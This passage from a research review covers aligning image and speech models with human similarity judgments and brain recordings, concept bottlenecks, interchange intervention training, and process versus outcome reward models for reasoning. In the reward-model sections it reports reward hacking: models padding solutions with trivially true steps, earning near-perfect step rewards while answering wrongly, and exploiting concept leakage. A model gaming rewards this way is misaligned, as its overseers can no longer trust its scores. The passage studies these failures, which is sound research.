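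In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to several widely used image models. Their human data came from THINGS, which contains 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people but covers only 1,854 pictures. Training directly on this data usually made the models worse at recognizing new classes from one example.

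The researchers therefore used the human answers to adjust a teacher, a large image model called SigLIP-So400m. They fitted a linear transformation to its representations, which raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. Chance is 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits any model to about 66.7%. The adjusted teacher then produced answer probabilities for ten million triplets of ImageNet photos, and the researchers trained other models to reproduce those probabilities. A penalty on changes to these models' weights helped preserve what they had already learned.

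Training moved the models' representations closer to human categories. Before training, one model placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colors, textures or backgrounds. Afterward, lizards were closer to other animals.

To test generalization, Muttenthaler and colleagues froze each model and trained a linear classifier on its representations. With one labeled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. The models also improved on all four BREEDS benchmarks, which test whether a classifier can recognize a category from subtypes absent from its training data, such as new breeds of dog. On ImageNet-A, a set of photos that image models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 points.

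Most of the one-example gain, however, also appeared in a control without the human judgments, in which Muttenthaler and colleagues trained the models on the teacher's original similarities. The version with human judgments did better in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, but by a small margin. The judgments had a much larger effect on how closely the models matched people. The outputs of ViT-B, an image classifier, matched people's answers on 34.9% of the THINGS triplets before training, 47.5% after the control and 60.5% after the full method.

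On BREEDS, the evidence that human judgments helped is indirect. The teacher improved after training on its own adjusted judgments, so the gain did not come only from copying a stronger model. But the selection of triplets may also have helped, because two photos in each triplet came from one cluster of similar images and the third from another, which emphasizes the kind of broad category that BREEDS tests.

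The method also helped less when the original representations were better. SigLIP 2, a newer model than SigLIP, gained less on most tests, and on shifted versions of ImageNet the method made little difference or did harm. VisFIS and attention guidance also helped stronger models less. Model size alone does not explain these smaller gains, because the largest of the classifiers trained on ImageNet labels gained the most. With ten examples per class, its average accuracy rose by 8.3 points, compared with 2.4 for the smallest.

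### When being less human-like also works

Some models learn well from few examples even though their representations are unlike people's. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. The models that best matched the judgments learned new classes from the fewest examples. The least human-like models came next, and those in the middle did worst.

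Accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet followed the same pattern. The table gives averages for groups of five models, selected by how well their similarities correlated with people's.

| Test | Most human-like | Average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos that fool models (ImageNet-A) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

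Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted the U shape by treating learning as communication. A teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it more like a dog than a fish?" Let ε be the probability that the answer is reversed in the learner's own representation. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

At ε = 0, each answer carries one bit. At ε = 0.1, C is about 0.53, so the learner needs nearly twice as many answers. At ε = 0.5, the answers carry no information. At ε = 0.9, C is about 0.53 again, because a learner that knows most answers are reversed can flip every answer.

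The experiment tests this theory only loosely. In the theory, the worst learner agrees with people half the time, and a learner with lower agreement does better only because it systematically reverses human judgments. The researchers instead measured how far each model's agreement with people was from the average across models, whatever that average was. The least human-like models may also have done well for other reasons. For example, all models in the BEiT family had very low agreement with people and learned well from few examples, which could reflect their design.

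The study also compared existing models and did not train any to be more human-like, so it cannot show that making an unusual model slightly more human-like would harm it, although the theory allows for that. Muttenthaler and colleagues' method made much larger changes, raising one model's agreement with people from 34.8%, close to chance, to 60.8%.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths found weaker relationships on pictures of clothing, and weaker still on handwritten digits, which look least like the photos used to collect human similarity judgments.

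### Learning from brain recordings

Similarity judgments reveal representations only indirectly, so some researchers train networks on recordings of brain activity. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (Safarani, Nix and colleagues, 2021) used recordings from two macaques that looked at about 24,000 photos. The recordings covered 458 neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input.

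The researchers trained a network to predict the neurons' responses, then used it to generate responses to all the photos in an image classification dataset. A second network learned to classify the photos and predict these responses at the same time. Both tasks used the same early layers, so the neural data could shape the classifier's features.

The researchers then tested the classifier on 14 kinds of image distortion it had not seen in training. It was more robust than an ordinary classifier to nine of them, mostly noise, blur and digital artifacts, but no better in simulated weather such as fog. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the responses so that these no longer matched the photos.

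The content of the responses therefore mattered, but they did not have to come from a brain. In another version, the classifier learned to predict the responses of an artificial network trained on distorted images. The classifier became nearly as robust as that network in most cases, though it was trained only on clean images.

Shuffled recordings have sometimes helped. *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) used V1 recordings from anesthetized monkeys and found that shuffled data raised ordinary accuracy about as much as real data. But real data also made the networks more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors.

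Networks can also become robust to adversarial images without becoming more brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) examined nine networks trained on such images. Their representations were no closer to activity in V4 and IT, two later visual areas of the macaque brain, than those of ordinary networks.

In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) used fMRI scans of eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories. fMRI measures changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. They trained three speech models, Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the part of Whisper that processes audio, to predict the scans from the sound.

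They then tested the models on datasets not used in this training. All three improved at tasks such as recognizing words and speech sounds. The exception was recognizing emotion, which depends heavily on tone of voice. One model got slightly better at it and two got slightly worse.

Extra training alone is unlikely to explain these gains. Models trained on scans from the wrong parts of the stories generally did worse than the original models, and further training on the audio alone changed little. A fairer comparison was with models trained to predict the representations of a larger speech model. The brain-trained models generally beat these too, except on emotion.

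The scans may mainly have supplied information about meaning. Speech models trained to match the representations of text models such as GPT-2 improved on the two tasks where training on brain scans had helped most, so the benefit may not require brain data. Training on brain scans also helped with new tasks, but the tests did not measure whether it made the models robust to a shift in the data, because each task's training and test data came from the same dataset.

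### Human concepts as a bottleneck

Similarity judgments and brain recordings shape many numbers at once, and no single number has an obvious meaning. A concept bottleneck model instead computes a short list of named properties and bases its answer only on that list. To identify a bird, it might first score "black wings" and "hooked beak", then choose a species from the scores:

concept scores = g(image)

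answer = f(concept scores)

People label the concepts in the training images, and the loss penalizes errors in both the model's concept scores and its final answer. Although people choose the concepts, the model may not recognize each one the way a person would.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested whether this helps when backgrounds change. The researchers cut birds out of their photos and pasted them onto new scenes. In training, each species had its own type of background, so black-billed cuckoos might always appear on forest paths. In the test, they might appear in coffee shops. The bottleneck models relied less on backgrounds than standard models and were more accurate.

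The likely reason is that species share concepts. If 20 species have black wings and each has its own background, black wings appear against 20 different backgrounds, so a background that identifies the species perfectly is a poor cue for black wings.

This works only if the concepts are not tied to the background. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), the concept list for another dataset of birds on misleading backgrounds had 533 entries, some of which described the background. A model can use such entries to rely on the background, but because they have names, a person can find and remove them, as the researchers did.

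Leakage, in which the concept scores carry extra information about the answer, is harder to spot. Suppose two species both have black wings. When the two parts of the model train together, the model might learn to score "black wings" at 0.91 for one species and 0.99 for the other. Both scores look correct to a person, but the second part can use the difference to tell the species apart. If that difference comes from the background, the model is still using a shortcut despite the bottleneck, and the "black wings" score hides it.

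This is another form of loss hacking, because the concept loss barely penalizes the difference between 0.91 and 0.99. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would remove this signal, but it would also hide uncertainty, for example when a branch covers the wing. The model would also lose accuracy if the list left out properties it needs.

### Swapping values inside the network

Leakage is possible because the loss measures each score but not how the rest of the network uses it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced interchange intervention training, which directly tests how the network uses its internal values. The designer specifies a simple procedure for the task and chooses which internal values should represent each intermediate result. Training then swaps those values between inputs and checks that the answer changes as the procedure requires.

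Suppose a network must add three numbers, and the designer wants it to add the first two before adding the third. The designer assigns a group of neurons to hold the sum of the first two. One step of training goes as follows:

1. Choose a base input, such as 1 + 2 + 3, and a source input, such as 4 + 5 + 6.
2. Work out what the procedure would give if the intermediate sum came from the source. That sum is 4 + 5 = 9, and the base supplies the final 3, so the target is 12.
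3. Run the network on the source input and save the values of the chosen neurons.
4. Run the network on the base input, but replace the values of those neurons with the saved ones.
5. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to 12.

A network could store the sum of the first two numbers in those neurons but compute its answer by another route. It would pass a test that only reads the neurons, but after the swap it would still answer 6 instead of 12, so the loss would be high. A loss of zero guarantees that the network implements the designer's procedure, at least for the inputs and swaps that the loss covers. Training on this loss rules out surface mimicry more directly than the other methods do.

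The same paper tested the method on three tasks with systematic generalization benchmarks, which check whether a model has learned a general solution. It compared the method with two other ways of using the same procedures: training the network on additional objectives derived from them, and using them to create more training examples. Networks trained with swaps generalized better than both, and their internal structure matched the procedures more closely. The benefit therefore came from how the procedures were used in training as well as from the knowledge they contained.

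Interchange intervention training does not require the imposed procedure to be human. The designer in the example could have added the last two numbers first, which gives the same totals, and nobody measured which order people use. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) used the method to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes. It imposed a diagram of causes and effects rather than a record of how anyone makes such predictions. Results with this method support giving a network a sound internal structure, whether or not people share it.

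### Shape bias as a side effect

Image networks trained on ordinary photos often rely on texture, while people rely more on shape. Such a network might label a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Researchers trained networks on restyled photos, which keep an object's outline but replace its textures with those of a painting. These networks relied more on shape and were more accurate on images with noise, blur and other corruptions, which suggested that the more human-like strategy had made them more robust.

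*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) tested that explanation and rejected it. A stronger preference for shape did not predict greater robustness to corruptions. The researchers concluded that restyling works as a strong form of data augmentation, which varies the training images so that a network cannot depend on fragile details. This encourages the network to learn robust features, whether or not they involve shape, and the preference for shape is mostly a byproduct. The study covered only corruptions, so shape could still matter for other kinds of shift, such as a change of background.

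## Checking reasoning steps or checking answers

People can check written reasoning steps more easily than internal representations. The main tool for supervising these steps is the process reward model, which scores each one. The alternative is an outcome reward model, which takes the same solution as input but is trained only on whether the final answer was right.

### From step labels to rewards

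Lightman and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. People labeled each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. "Neutral" covered ambiguous steps, such as those that were valid but unhelpful. The labelers saw the correct answer but no worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them toward one route. Most of the solutions they saw had a wrong answer but a high score from the current process reward model. In a simulation, choosing solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient. The training set had about 800,000 labels.

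Human labels are expensive, so many later projects use automatic ones. One method has a model finish the solution many times from each step, and counts the step as good if the model can still reach the right answer. This can mislabel steps, because a model can recover from a mistake. Another method asks language models to judge each step. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) ran 16 separate checks of each solution and took a majority vote on every step. The votes matched the researchers' own labels for 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. When the checker was shown the correct answer, it tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly.

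Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, give the usual training loss for one solution:

loss = −(1/T) Σ_t [z_t log q_t + (1 − z_t) log(1 − q_t)]

Here z_t is 1 if step t is correct and 0 otherwise, q_t is the scorer's probability that the step is correct, and T is the number of steps up to the first mistake. An outcome reward model uses the same kind of loss with a single label for the whole solution.

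Comparing solutions requires one score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Others use the lowest step score. The system can then sample many solutions and return the one with the highest overall score. In reinforcement learning, the scores become rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the reward for a step as log q_t, which is close to zero when the scorer rates the step as very likely correct and strongly negative when it rates the step as very likely wrong.

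A hypothetical problem shows how checking reasoning steps differs from checking answers. A shelf has 2 rows of 2 boxes, each box holds 5 cups, and 3 cups break. How many cups are left?

| Step | Solution A | Score | Solution B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 rows × 2 boxes = 4 boxes | 0.95 | 2 rows + 2 boxes = 4 boxes | 0.20 |
| 2 | 4 × 5 = 20 cups | 0.95 | 4 × 5 = 20 cups | 0.95 |
| 3 | 20 − 3 = 17 cups | 0.90 | 20 − 3 = 17 cups | 0.90 |
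| Product of scores | | 0.81 | | 0.17 |
| Lowest score | | 0.90 | | 0.20 |

Both solutions end in 17, so an answer check rewards them equally. But solution B adds where it should multiply, which gives the right answer only because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2. With 3 rows of 4 boxes, its method would give 7 boxes instead of 12. With the log reward, B's first step gets −1.61 and A's gets −0.05, so training directly discourages the mistake. Answer checks would also catch it if the training problems included shelves of other sizes. Step labels therefore help most when a wrong method still gives the right answers on the training problems.

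### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues measured errors in answers and steps separately, using a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school problems. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the system chose one by majority vote on the answer or with a reward model.

| Training | How the system chose | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
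| SFT on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| RL on answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| SFT, then RL on step scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| SFT, then RL on outcome-model scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

Training on answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as imitating human solutions, but more of those answers came with faulty steps. In one solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total. The step-error rates are noisy, however. The 19.8% rate would fall to 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and rise to 31.7% if only one did.

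The last row of the table is surprising because an outcome reward model led to as few step errors as a process reward model. The outcome model's scores agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that the result may hold only in fields like mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

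They also tested the models on pre-algebra problems from MATH, which are harder and written differently. Every model got between 60% and 70% of the answers wrong, and the type of supervision made no noticeable difference. Models that had made fewer errors in their reasoning steps on familiar problems were not noticeably more accurate on these.

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and far more labels, and did find that checking steps led to more correct answers. Their process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, and its lead over the outcome model and majority voting grew with the number of solutions to choose from. Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, the researchers also trained small models on identical ones, using the large process reward model to supply the labels. Step labels worked better at every dataset size.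 The researchers think Uesato and colleagues saw little difference in answers because they had few step labels.

On Lightman and colleagues' out-of-distribution test, which used newly published exams, the process reward model again did best:

| Exam | Questions | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
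| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competition mathematics) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The outcome model did worse than a simple vote on the three AP exams, which American high-school students take for college credit. It beat the vote only on competition mathematics, the kind of problem it had trained on. The process model beat the vote on every exam, as one would expect if step labels had taught it something more general. But the samples are small, and its lead over the vote in calculus is only three questions. The study also used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

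### Other subjects and longer solutions

The advantage of step labels has not carried over well to subjects other than mathematics. Lee and colleagues compared process reward models, which are trained on step labels, with outcome reward models, which are trained on answer labels, across 14 subjects, including law, health and history. Some of the models output a score directly, and others wrote out a check of the solution before judging it. Among models that output a score directly, step labels did better in mathematics, as in earlier work, but the two kinds of label worked about equally well across the 14 subjects. Among models that wrote out a check, the one trained on answer labels was clearly better, and it was the most reliable of all the models compared.

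Part of the explanation is that longer solutions give a scorer that checks each step more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about a third of sound 20-step solutions. Lee and colleagues prove that a process reward model's expected squared error (on a log scale) grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, provided that the error on each step stays above some minimum and errors on different steps are not too strongly correlated. The corresponding bound for an outcome reward model does not depend on length.

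Process reward models also do badly on solutions that recover from a mistake. The usual training loss ignores every step after the first mistake, on the assumption that none of them can be right. Yet reasoning models often correct their own mistakes. In ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions in which experts marked the first error, 15.3% of the solutions contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. Process reward models did particularly poorly on these, and the larger ones did worse than the smaller ones. The outcome models' performance dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so these models were not simply recognizing answers.

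The comparison between subjects is confounded, though, because people labeled the mathematical steps, while a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, labeled the steps in the 14-subject data. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the mathematical labels, the process reward model that output scores directly became much less accurate. Poor labels could therefore explain some of its weakness outside mathematics.

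Other work suggests that what the scorer learns to judge also matters. *ContextPRM* (2025) trained a scorer to judge whether steps follow logically from one another, rather than rely on subject-specific signs of correctness. This improved results outside mathematics. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) found that process reward models could also help write programs.

Even within mathematics, scorers can do worse on harder problems. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* reports that a 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels had an F1 score of 68.2 on ProcessBench's grade-school problems and 44.3 on its hardest olympiad set. F1 here balances accuracy on flawed solutions against accuracy on sound ones.

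### Rewarding steps during training

Choosing among finished solutions leaves the model that wrote them unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes it, so the scorer's mistakes matter more.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, July 2026) compared reward types for training a model with 0.5 billion parameters, keeping the other training settings the same. The step reward was the share of the model's steps whose results matched a calculation in the human-written reference solution, with a penalty for very long solutions. Accuracy was measured on 1,319 grade-school problems, and the share of valid traces on 45 of them.

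| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 61.1% | 60% |

The step reward improved accuracy by ten points, but fewer of the traces were logically sound. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which describes the step-rewarded traces as more valid. These traces were long and often inconsistent, perhaps because the model could earn reward for separate calculations without connecting them into an argument. Adding a small reward for the answer largely fixed this. However, giving steps a weight of only 10% lowered accuracy to 49.3%, below that of the answers-only model.

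Each result comes from a single training run, so even the ten-point gap is uncertain. The step reward also gave partial credit to solutions with wrong answers, which helps a weak model that rarely gets everything right. The experiment can't separate that benefit from the benefit of matching human steps. A fairer test would use correct reference solutions that no person would write.

Rahman and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model, with rewards from a verifier that checked each step and then judged the whole solution. The verifier had no access to the correct answers. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks reached 47.4%, compared with 43.9% when the reward came from checking answers and 34.5% before reinforcement learning. Rewards assigned by coin flip brought no improvement, so the gain depended on the verifier's judgments. Some of the gain may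 have come from stronger models, because the verifier had 14 billion parameters and was trained on the judgments of a 32-billion-parameter model.

They also tried a reward that counted steps directly:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

A model can exploit this formula by padding its solutions. A failed solution with one bad step out of three earns 0.4 × 2/3 ≈ 0.27. With seven trivially true steps added, it earns 0.4 × 9/10 = 0.36, though it is no closer to the answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that models often learn to add correct but unnecessary steps, or to write very few, without answering more accurately. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues found that models trained only on step scores could earn nearly perfect rewards while getting almost every answer wrong. DeepSeek dropped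 step rewards partly because of such exploitation.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that training with answer checks teaches models to guess an answer and then verify it, because guessing gets more reward than giving up and a correct guess gets the same reward as a correct derivation. The paper has not tested this by varying the training.

### When answers carry enough information

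Theory can help explain why step labels matter in some experiments and not in others. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that answer labels can be statistically almost as good as step labels. The idea resembles working out prices from receipts. If a pen and a notebook cost $5, a pen and an eraser $3, and a notebook and an eraser $4, the pen must cost $2, although no receipt lists its price. In the same way, a learner can look for step rewards that add up to the observed totals, then train on those rewards. With high probability, its error in predicting how well a new model will do is at most a constant times

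H^(3/2) × √(C log(M/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n the number of labeled solutions, M the number of candidate reward functions and δ the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage, defined as the largest ratio of how often the new model takes a particular step in a particular situation to how often the training solutions do. If H doubles and C stays the same, the guarantee requires eight times as many labeled solutions, a large but feasible increase.

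The result assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards, that the candidates include the true reward function, and that C is reasonably small, meaning that the training solutions include the steps the new model will take. Correct reasoning fits the first assumption poorly, because one invalid step invalidates the whole proof but lowers a sum of step rewards only slightly. If each step is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 100-step argument has 99 correct steps on average but only a 37% chance of being entirely correct.

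Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, uses that example and proves a contrasting result for long chains. Suppose we want to know from final outcomes alone whether step t is sound or flawed. Right after the step, the two cases differ statistically by an amount Δ². Each later step preserves at most a fraction η of that difference, because a flawed solution may recover and a sound one may go wrong. The number of outcome labels needed is then at least

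n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H − t) × Δ²)

where ε is the tolerated error. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, judging a step 50 steps before the end takes at least about 1,600 labels, and judging one 100 steps before the end takes about 305,000. A million labels reach back about 110 steps. If η is 0.7, they reach back only about 32.

Emadi assumes that what happens next depends only on the current logical state of the solution, and that every step shrinks the difference by at least a fixed proportion. The two theorems do not conflict, because under Emadi's assumptions C can grow exponentially with the number of steps, which makes the guarantee of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie useless. But if a mistake always carries through to the answer and nothing else goes wrong, η can be 1 and the barrier disappears. Short arithmetic problems nearly meet these conditions, which may be why answer labels did so well in Uesato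 and colleagues' experiments.

People don't need to label every step, even on long chains. A label partway through restarts the decay, so Emadi recommends spacing labels evenly when every step weakens the signal by the same amount. The theorem also concerns learning from outcomes alone, but a language model that can already recognize many bad steps has less to learn.

### Step-checking learned from answers

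In September 2026, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* showed that training with answer labels alone can improve a model's ability to find mistakes in reasoning steps. A 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, read a solution, wrote out its thoughts, labeled each step and judged whether the final answer was right. It earned reward only if this last judgment was correct. After training on 3,200 solutions, its F1 score for finding mistakes on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2. Earlier scorers trained on human step labels reached 56.5 and 59.1, but they were built on older models.

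The improvement depended largely on the written thoughts. A similar model gained 13.9 points when it wrote out its thoughts, but only 0.7 when it wrote just the labels. Presumably, checking the steps in writing helped the model judge the answer, so rewarding good judgments also reinforced careful checking.

This did not always work. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly became better at judging answers, but its step-checking peaked early and then got worse, which suggests that it had found a shortcut. Gains were also smaller on tasks in which a model uses tools such as web search. On these tasks, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. A model can fail such a task because it never looked something up, even if no single step was wrong, so the outcome is weaker evidence of whether the steps were correct.

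Better step-checking also barely improved the choice of answers. When the trained model picked among eight solutions to each problem, it was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% before training and 67.8% for majority voting.

### Proofs in which every step counts

Checking the final answer cannot assess a mathematical proof, because the problem already states the conclusion. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned to write proofs using a trained verifier. The verifier looks for problems in a proof, and a second check, called meta-verification, tests whether those problems are real. Without this check, the verifier could justify a low score with made-up errors. Training also rewards the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in its own work before submitting it.

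As the model gets better at writing proofs, they become harder to judge. DeepSeek then spends more computation checking them and uses the results to train the verifier further, without human annotation. The model performed strongly in competition mathematics, but its verifier is still learned, so it could in principle reward a convincing but incorrect proof.

Proof assistants such as Lean avoid that problem. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Whether Lean accepts or rejects a proof can serve as an outcome reward, but this reward also covers the whole process, because Lean would reject a proof for a single invalid step like the lucky addition in the cups problem. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant.

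Lean accepts proofs that do not resemble human reasoning. A single command can start an automatic search that fills in thousands of small inferences no mathematician would write down.

### Correct steps and human standards

Most of the gains from step supervision seem to come from the steps being correct rather than resembling human ones. The best way Lightman and colleagues found to combine step scores counted neutral steps as good, so the scorer did not need to penalize valid steps that people found unhelpful. Rahman and colleagues improved a model without human step labels. Palandye and colleagues rewarded agreement with human solutions, but only with the numbers in them, which were also correct.

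In mathematics, correctness is easy to separate from human judgment. In law or medicine, no program can check whether an argument is sound, and a good step is partly one that competent people would accept, so training a model to take good steps also makes its reasoning more human-like in that respect. Expert labels also cost the most in these fields. The step labels that performed poorly in Lee and colleagues' tests came from a language model, so the tests don't show whether labels from lawyers or doctors would have done better.

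## Do example reasoning steps have to be correct or human?

Developers can have a model imitate worked solutions instead of scoring its own steps. Solutions written by people are usually also correct and orderly. Researchers have separated the effects of these properties by damaging the examples in controlled ways, and by having people and models solve the same problems. Many errors in the examples did little harm, and the examples did not have to come from people. Whether the steps fit together and suited the model mattered more.

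### Steps that belong to another problem

The most extreme test used reasoning steps that had nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The networks started from random weights and were trained only on 500,000 examples, each with a maze, a reasoning trace and a correct path.

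As in Thought Cloning, a program wrote the traces, this time by running A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each cell a score, which is the number of steps from the start plus the horizontal and vertical distance to the goal, and always explores the cell with the lowest score next. If the goal is at (2, 5), a cell at (1, 4) that is one step from the start scores 1 + 2 = 3, and the trace records it as "create 1 4 c1 c2". Because the rules of A* are exact, software could check every line a model wrote.

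For another set of models, the researchers shuffled the traces among the mazes, so each maze came with what looked like a proper search of a different maze. The table shows the share of test mazes the models solved. Wilson mazes have no loops, Searchformer mazes have walls in random places, and the cave-like mazes appeared in neither training set.

| Training mazes | Traces | Wilson | Searchformer | Cave-like |
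|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Searchformer | Correct | 40.8% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Searchformer | Swapped | 45.8% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Training on traces helped a great deal, but the traces did not have to match the maze. On the cave-like mazes, traces swapped in from other mazes worked better than correct ones. They still did when the Searchformer runs were repeated with different starting weights (87.8% versus 66.3%).

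The models trained on swapped traces wrote out a search of a different maze and still often gave a correct path, so they must have found the path in a way the trace did not describe. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a trace may work like extra text in a prompt, which can help a model without meaning anything to a reader.

The swapped models may have done better for a simpler reason, which is that they can write out any search. A model trained on correct traces has to describe the maze it is given, and may go wrong more easily, especially if the maze is unfamiliar. By their count, the first error was malformed text in 31% of the traces from the Searchformer model trained on correct traces, compared with 4% for the model trained on swapped ones.

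The result may not extend to language models pretrained on a large amount of text. In an appendix experiment, the researchers fine-tuned one such model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the searches written out in English. Like Wilson mazes, corridor mazes have no loops, but their passages are longer.

| Training | Wilson | Corridor | Cave-like | Searchformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
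| Correct traces | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped traces | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

The paper calls these results largely consistent with the earlier ones, but here correct traces did better than swapped ones on all five types of maze tested, and swapped traces did worse than no traces on four. A network that starts from random weights can treat a trace as filler without doing worse, but a pretrained model has already learned to use the text it writes, so a trace about the wrong maze may mislead it.

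### Wrong numbers and shuffled steps

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of damage to its training examples a pretrained model can tolerate. They collected 4,618 correct mathematical reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and damaged them in various ways. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version and measured its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 56.7%.

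| Training traces | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 66.3% | – |
| Different traces, all with wrong answers | 63.1% | 3.2 |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% | 2.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% | 4.3 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% | 63.6 |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% | 9.1 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 10.2 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% | 16.8 |
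| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% | 21.8 |

Wrong numbers in the example steps did little harm until every digit was random, but shuffling the steps eliminated the whole benefit of training. The model trained on shuffled steps learned the words used in careful reasoning but not how to reason. It began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before it had written anything to reconsider.

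The experiment shows that models can tolerate scattered errors, but not that content is irrelevant, so the paper's subtitle goes too far in saying that structure matters and content does not. When 70% of the digits are random, the right digit still appears about 37% of the time (the untouched 30%, plus a tenth of the rest), and each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A model that learns the most common pattern can therefore still learn correct arithmetic. When every digit is random, all ten are equally common, so there is no arithmetic to learn.

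Small differences in the table may be noise. Removing a fifth of the sentences with words such as "wait" and "but" lowered the score by 4.0 points, while removing half lowered it by only 0.4.

The last row of the table seems to contradict the maze results, since training on steps from other problems made the model perform worse than no training. Pretraining may explain the difference, as it may have for Qwen3-8B. The traces were also corrupted differently. A swapped maze trace was a complete search of one maze, whereas these traces mixed steps from many problems, so a model trained on them would refer to a "Case 2" without having written a Case 1.

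### Habits that prepare a model for reinforcement learning

Example solutions can also affect how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which each have about 3 billion parameters, both performed poorly at first. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%.

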